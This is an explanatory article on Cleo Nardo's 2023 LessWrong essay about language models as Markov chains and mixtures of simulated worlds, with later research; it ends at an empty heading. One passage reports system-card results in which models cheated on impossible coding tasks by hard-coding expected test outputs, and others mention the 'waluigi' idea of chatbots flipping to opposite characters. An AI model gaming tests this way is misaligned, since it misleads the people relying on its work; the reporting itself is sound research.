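# Cleo Nardo's "Remarks 1–18 on GPT"

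## The post and the ideas it builds on

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* is an essay in eighteen numbered parts about large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Cleo Nardo published it on 20 March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of AI. GPT is a family of language models from OpenAI, which had released GPT-4 six days earlier. Many of the essay's numbers are for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Nardo uses "GPT" to mean language models in general, but in a footnote asks other people to stop doing so because it promotes OpenAI over its competitors.

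The main theses are that a model generating text is a dynamical system with laws of its own, that it behaves as a weighted mixture of simulated worlds, and that prompting it is a kind of programming. Nardo describes the contents as "highly-compressed insights", which is fair, because definitions, lemmas and exercises for the reader follow each other with little connecting prose. In the opening note, Nardo names Remarks 3 and 15 as the most important, but in Remark 2 itself calls that remark the most critical point of the article.

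Nardo's essay is in a LessWrong series called "Simulators", which is also the title of a 2022 essay by a writer who goes by Janus. Much of Nardo's vocabulary comes from Janus's essay and makes little sense without some idea of how a language model produces text.

### How a language model writes

Language models process and produce text as tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Tokens do not always match the units a person would see in the text. One reader of Nardo's essay pointed out that a run of sixteen zeros can be a single token.

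All the model does is take a stretch of text, the prompt, and return the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nardo writes this as a function μ: T^k → Δ(T), where T is the set of tokens, T^k is the set of all strings of k tokens, and Δ(T) is the set of probability distributions over tokens.

Developers obtain this function by training a neural network on a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In Janus's example, the sentence "The answer is a question" supplies four exercises. The network has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. After each batch of exercises, the training program adjusts the network's numerical parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion) to reduce a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7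 and a probability of 1% gives about 4.6. The average penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. A well-trained network therefore divides its probability among several tokens when the text could continue in several ways.

To generate text, software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the function again. It usually samples the token, meaning that it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" the model gives "mat" 60%, "sofa" 30% and "roof" 10%. At temperature 1 the software samples from these probabilities unchanged. At any other positive temperature τ it first raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and a temperature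 of 2 gives 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, here "mat".

The model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, and the window's length in tokens is the k in Nardo's formula. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, the figure in Remark 5 (Remark 15 has 4,096, one of several slips in the numbers). GPT-4 came with 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768, or about fifty pages. In Nardo's account, when a text outgrows the window, the model always drops the oldest token.

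A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer, five more questions or the next page of a novel. Developers who want a chatbot train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was trained this way, whereas the original GPT-3 was a base model. "Simulators" and most of Nardo's remarks are based on next-token training, which is a limitation because the models most people use have also had a lot of other training.

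### Janus's "Simulators"

Janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong on 2 September 2022, after spending hundreds of hours generating text with GPT-3. People who worried about advanced AI had drawn up categories for it long before such systems existed, and many of the categories came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Janus went through them and found that GPT fitted none.

An agent chooses actions to bring about a goal. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, tends to produce agents. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, the trained system is itself the agent that pursues the goal. With GPT, the trained system is separate from the agents it simulates. The same network can write the lines of a smuggler and of the border guard who catches him, and it will end the smuggler's scene with no sign of reluctance if the story calls for it. Janus generalised this into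 a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. A better predictor does not have to portray cleverer characters, since predicting what an unintelligent character would do also takes skill.

Janus objected to the idea that GPT is an agent with a single goal, to predict text well. Such an agent would have a reason to make its task easier, for instance by steering conversations towards predictable text, and nothing in the training encourages this. The training text already exists, and nobody samples the network's own output while it learns, so training never rewards the network for the consequences of what it writes. This is a good argument about incentives in base models, but it does not prove that such a goal cannot arise. It also does not apply to RLHF, where the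 developers sample the model's answers and reward it for them.

The word "oracle" doesn't fit GPT for a different reason. An oracle, in Bostrom's sense, gives true answers to questions. GPT's training favours likely text, which contains errors, jokes and lies wherever people tend to write them. If someone asks GPT a question, it predicts which token would come next after that question in a document, which can be very different from answering it truthfully. Janus thought that the idea of GPT as an oracle had also misled the researchers who measured what GPT-3 could do. They gave it short questions with fixed answers, a habit from earlier systems, and took the score as the model's ability. The model might have given better answers with a different prompt, or if it had written out intermediate steps and built on them.

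Janus argued more briefly that GPT does not fit the remaining categories. A tool, such as Google Maps, serves one task, but nobody trained the original GPT-3 for any of the tasks people use it for. A genie carries out orders, which a base model may or may not do. Machine-learning researchers also had the term behaviour cloning for a system that copies a demonstrator's skill, but GPT learned from a vast number of writers and sensibly continues prompts that none of them wrote.

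Janus proposed the word "simulator". The model is a rule that takes the current state of a text and gives probabilities for the next state. Sampling applies this rule repeatedly, adding one token to the text each time. Whatever appears in the text is a simulacrum, whether a shop assistant, a committee or a thunderstorm. Several simulacra can exist at once, and they can have conflicting goals.

This view rests on a comparison with the laws of physics, which govern how one state of the world leads to the next. They apply to rocks and people alike, and they have no goals, even though people can. When a student fails an exam, nobody treats the failure as a limit of the laws of physics, even though the student's pen moved according to them. In Janus's view, people made the equivalent mistake about GPT when they read a wrong answer as the limit of the model, although it showed only what one simulacrum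 did under one prompt. The answer to "Is GPT an agent?" therefore depends on whether "GPT" means the simulator, which is not an agent, or its simulacra, some of which are.

Janus did not consider the parallel exact. Physics acts on the complete state of the world, but a page of text leaves out most of the situation that produced it, so the simulation has to fill in details as it goes. A real chemist's knowledge is part of the chemist, while much of a simulated chemist's knowledge has to come from the network's parameters, which belong to the rule. The comparison treats the text as what changes over time, one token per step, and doesn't require the network to contain a working model of a writer's brain.

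### What Nardo adds

"Simulators" makes its case almost entirely in prose, and Janus left the exact form of the physics comparison for later. Nardo tries to supply it, and begins by distinguishing two meanings of "GPT". Static GPT is the function μ, which makes one prediction for one prompt. Dynamic GPT is the process of repeatedly sampling a token from μ, appending it to the text and, once the window is full, dropping a token from the start. Janus had already separated the rule from the things that evolve under it. Nardo adds that a window of fixed length has only finitely many possible fillings, or page-states, so the mathematics of Markov chains applies to the process. Nardo calls the study of this process LLM Dynamics.

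Nardo also gives a formula for the simulacra, in which μ's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of many simulated worlds that produce text. Nardo calls each world a premise and its weight an amplitude, a term from quantum physics that here means an ordinary probability. A premise can contain many simulacra, as a play contains many characters. Nardo had earlier used "simulacra" for the worlds as well, and corrects this in Remark 8. The larger aim is to derive the description in terms of worlds and characters from the description in terms of tokens, much as physicists try to derive tables and tigers from quantum states. This programme is called "semiotic physics", a name already in use on LessWrong in February 2023.

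Remark 6 restates the central conjecture of "The Waluigi Effect", an essay Nardo had published on 3 March, in the terms of LLM Dynamics. In that essay, a luigi is the well-behaved character that a developer wants from a chatbot. A waluigi, named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's Mario games, has the opposite traits and may be posing as the luigi.

Readers have disputed whether it helps to study the running model as a dynamical system and its prompt as a program, or whether that only restates what the network does in more complicated notation. They have also disputed whether the model is in any substantial sense a mixture of simulated worlds, and whether chatbots tend to turn into the opposite of the character their developers wanted.

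| Question | Remark | Nardo's claim in brief |
|---|---|---|
| The running model and its prompts | 1 | Generation adds a token and deletes one, and both steps shape behaviour. |
| | 2 | "GPT" means two things, the function μ and the process of running it. |
| | 3 | Safety researchers study the network too much and the running process too little. |
| | 4 | Dynamic GPT is a Markov chain whose states are page-states. |
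| | 5 | Output turns monotonous when the process enters page-states that it is unlikely to leave. |
| | 11 | Prompt engineering means choosing a starting point that sends the process where the engineer wants. |
| | 15 | GPT is a computer with the context window as its memory, so what it can do depends on the prompt. |
| | 16 | Larger windows will allow high-level prompting languages whose instructions are characters. |
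| The mixture of simulated worlds | 7 | Laws about characters and stories should emerge from token-level laws, as they do in physics. |
| | 8 | μ is a weighted mixture of premises, and the text in the window updates the weights. |
| | 9 | On average the amplitudes stay roughly constant from one step to the next. |
| | 10 | One and the same μ splits into premises in many ways, so the theory needs a rule for choosing. |
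| | 12 | An "ecology" of simulacra could study how they interact. |
| | 13 | A complete theory would explain why training produces a simulator at all. |
| | 14 | An ideal, uncomputable predictor is a useful first approximation to real models. |
| | 17 | If the theory holds, simulacra are real in the sense in which everyday objects are. |
| | 18 | A field that explains part of the world deserves trust about the matching part of a language model. |
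| The waluigi | 6 | Waluigis form an absorbing set, a group of page-states that the process is very unlikely to leave. |

Nardo sorted the remarks a little differently in a reply to a user named cfoster0, counting only 7 to 10, 12 and 17 as being about simulators. In the highest-rated comment under the essay, cfoster0 had criticized it for mixing interesting intuitions with obscure restatements of known results and strained analogies. Another reader thought this unfair and urged people to read the essay anyway.

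The post is hard to follow partly because it is compressed. Nardo leaves to forthcoming articles the argument that Dynamic GPT is more likely than Static GPT to be an agent, and a link between the Markov chain and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the problem in Remark 10, Nardo points to solutions in quantum mechanics but omits the details "for the sake of brevity". LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Simulator Theory*, lists posts up to June 2026, including two long ones from March 2026 on experimental evidence for the theory. It lists none by Nardo after the *Remarks*.

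## The running model as a Markov chain and a computer

Nardo argues that AI safety researchers focus too much on Static GPT, the function that makes one prediction, and too little on Dynamic GPT, the process that people interact with. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Even if they could explain every prediction, they might not foresee where a thousand predictions in a row would lead, because simple rules applied repeatedly can produce complicated behaviour. Nardo compares this to Stockfish, a chess program. Everything Stockfish does depends on the processor it runs on, but someone who wants to know why it sacrificed a knight will learn little from studying the processor.

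Static and Dynamic GPT also differ in what they can compute. One prediction takes a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, cite a proof that a Transformer, the type of network behind GPT, cannot tell in one step whether a bit string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of ones. A model that writes out intermediate results can compute more, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step. So Nardo is right that facts about one prediction don't automatically carry over to the running process. It is less clear that the essay's mathematics is a good tool for studying that process.

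### Building the chain

A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, with the probabilities for the next move depending only on the current state. Dynamic GPT is a Markov chain because the software runs the same function at every step, and the function's only input is the text in the window. The chain's states are the page-states. GPT-3's window has 2,048 positions with 50,257 choices for each, so there are 50257^2048 page-states, or about 10^9628. Storing one page-state takes only about 4 kB. Nardo gives 31 kB, but a commenter called Nnotm noticed that this figure is in kilobits.

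At each step the page (t₁, …, t_k) becomes (t₂, …, t_k, G), where G is a token that the software samples from μ. Nardo collects the probabilities of these moves in a matrix P, with one row and one column for every page-state. The entry P_xy is the probability of going from page x to page y in one step. If y is x shifted one place to the left with a new token at the end, P_xy is the probability that μ assigns to the new token. Otherwise it is zero. Each row therefore has at most 50,257 nonzero entries out of 10^9628. The matrix is too large to store, but it holds the same information as μ.

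A made-up model with two tokens, a and b, and a window of two has a matrix small enough to print:

| Current page | to aa | to ab | to ba | to bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and P^n gives them for n steps. After k steps the software has deleted every token of the original page, so P^k describes the move from one full page of text to the next.

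### Three ways of getting stuck

Nardo uses the chain to explain mode collapse, in which a model gets trapped in monotonous text. The simplest kind is an absorbing state, a page that almost always leads back to itself. Nardo's example is a window filled with 2,048 zeros. The most likely next token is another zero, and once the software has added it and deleted the first one, the page is the same as before. Because its input never changes, the model has no way to track how many zeros have gone by, so it cannot recognize, for example, the 5,000th.

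A periodic orbit is a short cycle of pages. When the window is full of "the dog and the dog and", the process cycles through three page-states, which begin with "the", "dog" and "and". Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, mention a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions.

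Nardo's third kind is an absorbing set, in which the pages keep changing but stay within one group. For example, if a page contains random zeros and ones, the next token is a zero or a one with about equal probability. The new page looks random too, so Nardo concludes that the process will probably never leave the group. Nardo thinks waluigis also form an absorbing set.

A commenter, Mikhail Samin, disagreed. He argued that random bits contain accidental patterns, which language models tend to continue, so the text should become less and less random. Nardo replied that this was statistically unlikely, because order disappears more easily than it emerges. That is true of a gas in a box, but a language model learns in training to continue patterns. An experiment from before Nardo's essay, in the January 2023 Alignment Forum post that set out "semiotic physics", also favours Samin. Jan K had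 ada, a small OpenAI model, simulate coin flips, allowing only the tokens 0 and 1. Once ada had written the same digit four or five times in a row, it was very likely to keep writing it. A fair coin produces a run of five after 31 flips on average, so even if ada started out flipping fairly, it would usually reach such a run soon.

Later models' output seems to stay random for longer. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 models could write seemingly random sequences of 50 coin flips. When the prompt contained enough repeats of a pattern such as heads-tails-tails, the models switched sharply to repeating it. Neither experiment started from a full page of random bits, so it is unknown how long such a page would stay random in a large model.

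### Does the process ever leave, and does it forget?

Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection in a comment on *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. The network's last operation, called softmax, never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a different token is always possible and no page is strictly absorbing. Nardo had defined absorbing states loosely, as pages that the process is unlikely to leave, but also stated a false lemma that if the probability of staying is close to 1 for one step, it is close to 1 for any number of steps. In the small matrix above, page aa leads back to itself 99% of the time, but a process that starts there has only about a 49% chance of being there after 500 steps.

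Nardo answered, correctly, that a temperature of zero gives exactly absorbing states. At temperature zero each page has only one possible successor, and there are finitely many pages, so the process must eventually return to a page it has already visited and then repeat the same loop forever. There may be many such loops, and the prompt determines which one the process ends in. But Nardo then loses the random bits, which require a temperature above zero. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can create exact traps at higher temperatures.

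If every token keeps some probability, any page can follow any other in exactly k steps, because the model has some chance of writing out that page token by token. Nardo makes this point in Remark 4, where all entries of P^k are above zero. Two copies of the process that start from different prompts have some chance of landing on the same page in every k steps, and from then on they have the same probabilities for what follows. The influence of the prompt therefore shrinks towards zero, and the probabilities settle into a single stationary distribution π, which satisfies π = πP. For the small matrix, π is 49% each for aa and bb and 1% each for ab and ba.

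In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues prove this for language models in general, and mention Nardo's post in a footnote as a less detailed treatment of a similar idea. They count texts shorter than the window as states too, whereas Nardo pads them with null tokens. They also show that after n steps, the probability of being on any page differs from its stationary value by at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/k⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest entry of P^k. They trained a tiny model with two tokens and a window of three, and it reached its stationary distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

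For a real model the formula is almost useless. Each row of P^k has to sum to 1 over 10^9628 entries, so for GPT-3 ε cannot be larger than 10^−9628, and the formula gives no guarantee until the model has written about 10^9631 tokens. When Zekri and colleagues compare their tiny model with three real ones, they set ε to one in a million, which is far too high for windows of that size. Real models may forget much sooner, but the formula can't be used to work out when. A commenter called veered made a related complaint that Remarks 4 and 5 mostly list basic properties of any finite Markov chain. Another, cousin_it, expected the long run to consist of "mumble loops" and thought a model's early answers were more interesting.

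Real models do get stuck on pages that are hard to leave. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports tests of several open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. At low temperatures, all of them got caught in loops. Smaller models looped more than larger ones of the same family, and raising the temperature removed most of the looping. The more often a model had repeated a passage, the higher the probability it gave to repeating it again.

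### What happens when the window is full

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked where anyone used Nardo's rule of deleting the oldest token in practice. GPT-4's window was so long that users rarely filled it, and Nanda expected nearly all interesting behaviour to happen before any token was deleted. Nardo admitted that other people had the same doubts and was tempted to defer to Nanda, but still expected people to find uses for the long window. They could fill it with facts about the user, recent news, or a long "library prompt" of tested characters for later use.

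LeBleu, who programmed with OpenAI's models, objected that the company's interface returned an error instead of deleting anything when a text was too long, so the developer had to decide what to cut. LeBleu's own software replaced the oldest messages with a summary. Robert_AIZI, another commenter, pointed out that software can easily keep the start of the text and delete from a later position. ChatGPT presumably did this with its hidden instructions, since users could otherwise have removed them by writing a long enough message. However, a small version of GPT by Andrej Karpathy does use Nardo's rule. HLRS's *Transformers as Markov processes*, a blog post from the supercomputing centre in Stuttgart, points to the line of its code that crops long texts.

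By 2026 full context windows had become common in programming agents that work through long tasks. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes how three of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, handle a full window. Each has a command that replaces earlier text with a shorter summary written by the model. So Nanda's point was a good one about chats in 2023 but is weaker for today's agents, although these tools do not use Nardo's rule either.

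The rule affects the mathematics. If the software keeps a set of instructions at the start of the window, they remain in every state of the process, and each set has its own chain with its own stationary distribution. A summary also preserves some of the old text. If an agent can save files and read them later, the page alone no longer determines what comes next, so the states of the chain have to include the files.

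### Models left to talk to themselves

Experiments in which two copies of a model talk to each other with no person involved give striking evidence that the running process needs its own study. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's tests, describes connecting two copies with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or silence. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had not trained the model to do this.

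Opus 4 also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. But when Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before any bliss. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander suggests that a slight bias in each reply builds up as the reply becomes the next input. This would explain why single-question tests don't reveal the bias.

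Later models' conversations with themselves end differently. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies of each of several models, using similar open-ended prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 ended in spiritual bliss in 32% of its conversations, and no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did so. Claude Opus 4.6 ended by exchanging single emoji in 57% of its conversations. Mythos Preview ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies could not stop talking in 55% of its conversations.

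Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in models from different companies. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves or against a different model. They compared the replies by turning each into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, an approach Jan K had recommended for semiotic physics. When a model debated itself, its replies moved towards a region specific to that model, whatever the topic. The same happened when Ko and Geiping gave both copies a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. In mixed debates, some models influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

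One of their measures is weak evidence that the models' replies fall into separate regions. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own replies, and they take any value above one as a sign of separation. But that distance already includes the model's own spread, so the value is above one even for two models whose replies overlap completely. The repeated runs are better evidence, but they stop after 20 turns, so they show where debates tend to go, not whether the debates would stay there.

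These are the kind of emergent properties that Nardo wanted people to study. But the researchers found them by running the models and reading or measuring the output, and the theory of Markov chains would not have predicted Sanskrit from one model and farewells from another.

### The prompt as a program

Remark 11 defines prompt engineering in terms of the chain. The engineer decides how the text should behave in the long run, then looks for a starting page, or a random choice among starting pages, that produces this behavior. In Remark 15, Nardo compares the whole system to a computer with a von Neumann architecture, in which one memory holds both data and instructions. The function μ is the processor and the window is the memory. In the prompt "Translate into French: good morning", a person sees an instruction followed by data, but the model receives a single string of tokens.

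Nardo also calculates the size of this memory. One token out of 50,257 carries log₂(50257) ≈ 15.6 bits, so a window of 32,768 tokens holds about 512,000 bits, or 64 kB, as much as the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer. The standard version of GPT-4 had a quarter of that. Remark 15 doubles the length of the windows of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so Nardo's figures for those models are twice the correct size. By 2025 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered models with windows of about a million tokens, or nearly 2 MB at 15.6 bits per token, about the memory of a good personal computer of the late 1980s. These are upper limits, since most possible strings of tokens are gibberish.

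In Remark 2 Nardo calls Dynamic GPT "practically Turing-complete". A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A chain with finitely many states has limited memory, so it cannot strictly be Turing-complete. The same is true of a laptop, which people still call a universal computer, so it makes more sense to ask what a model can compute with the memory it has. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that, in an idealised case, transformers of fixed size with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as an ordinary computer with memory proportional to s, as long as the input fits in the window. This is a precise version of Nardo's claim that the window is the memory.

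Qiu and colleagues proved a similar result about prompts by designing a single Transformer that can compute anything computable if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a list of simple instructions, such as moving along a tape, writing a 0 or a 1, or jumping to another instruction if the current cell holds a 1. The network carries out the instructions one at a time and keeps a record in the text it writes. A prompt can therefore be a program. But they designed this network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited text, so their proof does not show that training on internet text produces anything like it.

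Cui and colleagues object that many such proofs need a larger window or more precise arithmetic for longer inputs, so the proofs describe a series of ever larger models rather than a single model that a company has trained and released. They show that a single model's computing power depends on how the software handles a full window. If the software summarizes the text, the memory stays the same size however long the input is. If the software keeps the text in a queue, where the model reads from the front and the software deletes the first token and adds the new one at the back, the memory grows with the input. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model. Nardo's rule deletes tokens permanently, so it also leaves the memory at a fixed size. Nardo was therefore right that deletion is more than a technical detail.

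In Remark 16, Nardo predicts that larger context windows will lead to high-level prompting languages, as larger memories once led to high-level programming languages. Nardo sketches one called EigenFlux, which starts with a novel-length prompt describing characters called Alice1, Alice2 and so on. A prompt engineer then writes a story about these characters, much as a programmer uses Python's "sort" command without knowing how it works. Engineers would test each character against attempts to make it misbehave, then combine characters into groups and test those too. Nardo hoped to use this method to build an AI safe and capable enough to automate AI safety research. ShardPhoenix, a commenter, doubted that the language would be practical, because each new model would need its own version, as a new type of processor would, and random sampling would make the programs unreliable.

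Remark 15's boldest claim is that questions such as "Is GPT-5 safe?" or "Is GPT-5 capable of drug discovery?" have no answer until someone specifies the prompt, just as nobody can say what an Apple Mac will do without knowing what is in its memory. This is a fair warning against judging a model by one prompt. But a processor's instructions have fixed meanings, while training determines what a prompt does to a language model. Anthropic started copies of Opus 4.1 and Mythos Preview from similar prompts, and the two models ended up producing very different text.

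The Opus 4 system card compares models more directly. Anthropic gave three models programming tasks that a hidden fault made impossible, and measured how often they cheated, for example by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A prompt telling the models not to cheat reduced the rate from 51% to 19% for Opus 4 and from 51% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. It made no real difference for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 78% of the time without it and 80% with it.

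## Whether the model is a mixture of simulated worlds

Remark 8 turns from strings of tokens to premises, the simulated worlds that produce text, and gives the model's prediction as a weighted average over them:

μ(t | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · μₛ(t | x)

Here x is the text so far, t is a possible next token and s is a premise. The term μₛ(t | x) is the probability that t comes next if s is the world producing the text. P(s | x) is the premise's weight, or amplitude. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

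P(s | x) = P(s) · μₛ(x) / P(x)

P(s) is the premise's weight before any text, μₛ(x) is the probability that the premise's world would produce x, and dividing by P(x) makes the weights sum to one. A premise gains weight if it made the text more likely than the other premises did, on average. A prompt is therefore evidence about which world is producing the text. If the prompt opens like a contract, premises involving a lawyer gain weight, and premises involving a child writing to Santa lose nearly all of theirs.

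Nardo's example is the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.9 to a fair coin, 0.05 to a coin that always lands heads and 0.05 to one that always lands tails. (The post at one point gives the fair coin 0.95, which would make the total 1.05.) The weights then change as follows:

| Tosses so far | Fair | Always heads | Always tails | Chance of heads next |
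|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 head | 90% | 10% | 0% | 55% |
| 3 heads | 69% | 31% | 0% | 65% |
| 5 heads | 36% | 64% | 0% | 82% |
| 10 heads | 2% | 98% | 0% | 99% |

### Why the weights should not drift

In Remark 9, Nardo points out that if a model like this samples its own text and has unlimited memory, the expected change in each weight is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The proof takes one line. Token t appears with probability μ(t | x) and multiplies the weight of premise s by μₛ(t | x)/μ(t | x), so the expected new weight is

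Σₜ μ(t | x) · P(s | x) · μₛ(t | x)/μ(t | x) = P(s | x) · Σₜ μₛ(t | x) = P(s | x).

For example, after one head the always-heads coin has a weight of 10%. There is a 55% chance of another head, which raises the weight to about 18%, and a 45% chance of tails, which reduces it to zero. The expected weight is still 10%. The proof assumes a temperature of 1. At temperature zero the model would output heads every time, and the weight would rise at every step.

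A finite window breaks the rule too. In Nardo's example, the window holds "311101011". The 3 is evidence against a string of only zeros and ones, but the software is about to delete it, so the weight of such strings will predictably rise. Nardo still calls the amplitudes "approximately martingale", but the error can be large. Suppose the window holds ten tosses, one tails followed by nine heads. The always-heads coin has zero weight, so the next toss is fair. The software then deletes the tails. Half the time, this leaves ten heads in the window and gives the always-heads coin a weight of 98%, so its expected weight rises from zero to 49% in one step.

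### Which worlds?

Other sets of premises give the same predictions as the three coins. One set has a single premise, μ itself, with a weight of 1. Another has a separate premise for each of the 2^100 possible sequences, in which Alice is certain to get that sequence. Each premise has a weight of 0.9 × 2^−100, except that all-heads and all-tails each get an extra 0.05. All three descriptions give the same probability for every toss, so no one can tell them apart by experimenting on the model's output. Similar trivial decompositions exist for any language model. Nardo calls this the preferred decomposition problem and admits that without a rule for choosing, the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

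The pragmatic answer is to choose whichever premises help people understand the model. With three coins, one could ask an expert on each coin for a prediction and average the answers. On this view, when GPT writes a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, it contains a simulated Caesar if historians of the late Roman Republic are the best people to predict the text. Nardo agrees that one should consult the historians, but wants the choice of premises to be based on an objective structure in μ.

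For coins, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, used in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), gives a rule that is at least partly objective. If the order of the tosses doesn't affect their probability, an endless series of tosses is equivalent to exactly one mixture of coins with fixed biases. This rule picks out Nardo's three coins and excludes both trivial answers. But it works only if one has already decided that the premises must be coins with fixed biases, and its condition about order fails for ordinary text, where word order matters a great deal.

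Nardo hopes to find the general rule in physics. Remark 7 proposes identifying the principles that link quantum states to everyday objects and copying them for language models. The essay's comparison table lists these principles as "Hairy maths" for physics and "Similar hairy maths (???)" for language models.

Physicists can also split a quantum state into parts in many ways. Proponents of the many-worlds interpretation, which Nardo draws on, usually solve this problem by choosing parts that hardly interfere with each other. That seems unlikely to help here, because Nardo's amplitudes are ordinary probabilities, which only add up and can't cancel out as quantum amplitudes can. Premises therefore never interfere, whichever set one chooses, so the test can't rule out any set. Nardo may have had a different solution in mind, perhaps one that uses the martingale property.

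This supports cfoster0's complaint that some of the claims "seem wrong or at least quite imprecise". Nardo offered in reply to split the essay up, but that doesn't make the theory more precise. Another commenter, veered, thought the complaint unfair but did suggest a rule of preferring premises that divide neatly into characters and have characters in common.

Nardo expects training to explain why models simulate anything, since a network with random parameters would not (Remark 13). As a first approximation to a trained model, Remark 14 describes LLM-∞, an imaginary predictor given the whole training text. It assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the text, favoring shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. No computer could run it. LLM-∞ is by construction a mixture of programs, but those programs need not contain characters. A real network might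 also arrive at similar predictions in some other way.

Nardo argues in Remark 17 that if the objective structure exists, simulacra are as real as tables. The argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful for explanation and prediction. Fundamental physics contains no tables, so people who believe in tables need a criterion like this, and Nardo thinks any criterion that counts tables as real will also count a simulated Caesar as real. This fits awkwardly with Nardo's rejection of the pragmatic answer, since Dennett's criterion is also about usefulness.

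Remark 18 extends the advice about historians to every field. Nardo considers a language model a small-scale copy of reality, so someone who trusts ecologists about tigers should, at least at first, trust them about simulated tigers. Nardo calls this epistemic pluralism. The ecology of simulacra in Remark 12 would apply it without tracing what the network does at each step.

### Is predicting the same as simulating?

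Critics of simulator theory have argued that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists passwords, each preceded by a scrambled code made from it. The author can compute each code in an instant, but a model that predicts text from left to right would have to break the code to predict the password. Similarly, a scientist can report what an experiment found, but a model has to predict the result. A perfect predictor would therefore have to be much more capable than the people who wrote its training text, and there is little reason to think it would work the way they do.

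That is a good argument about perfect predictors, but real models are far from perfect. In a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the other's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without breaking it. The argument also doesn't refute Nardo's formula, because the formula gives probabilities and not a method for computing them. But it does cast doubt on the idea that a network finds the probabilities by running each world forward in time.

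A related objection is that much of prediction is problem-solving. To continue "347 × 28 =" correctly, a network has to work out the product, no matter who is supposed to be writing. Human actors, too, use knowledge that their characters lack. Defenders of Janus reply that the simulation is the text, not the network's inner workings. Critics then ask what the theory rules out, since any program that proceeds step by step, including AlphaZero, would count as a simulator.

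The best answer is that AlphaZero would not continue in the style of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if given the first 20 moves of one of his games, because its training favours the strongest move. A language model's training favours the move Carlsen would make. This difference is real, but it supports only the claim that language models imitate many kinds of writer. Remark 8 also states that μ maintains a good model of every premise, which needs separate evidence.

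### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

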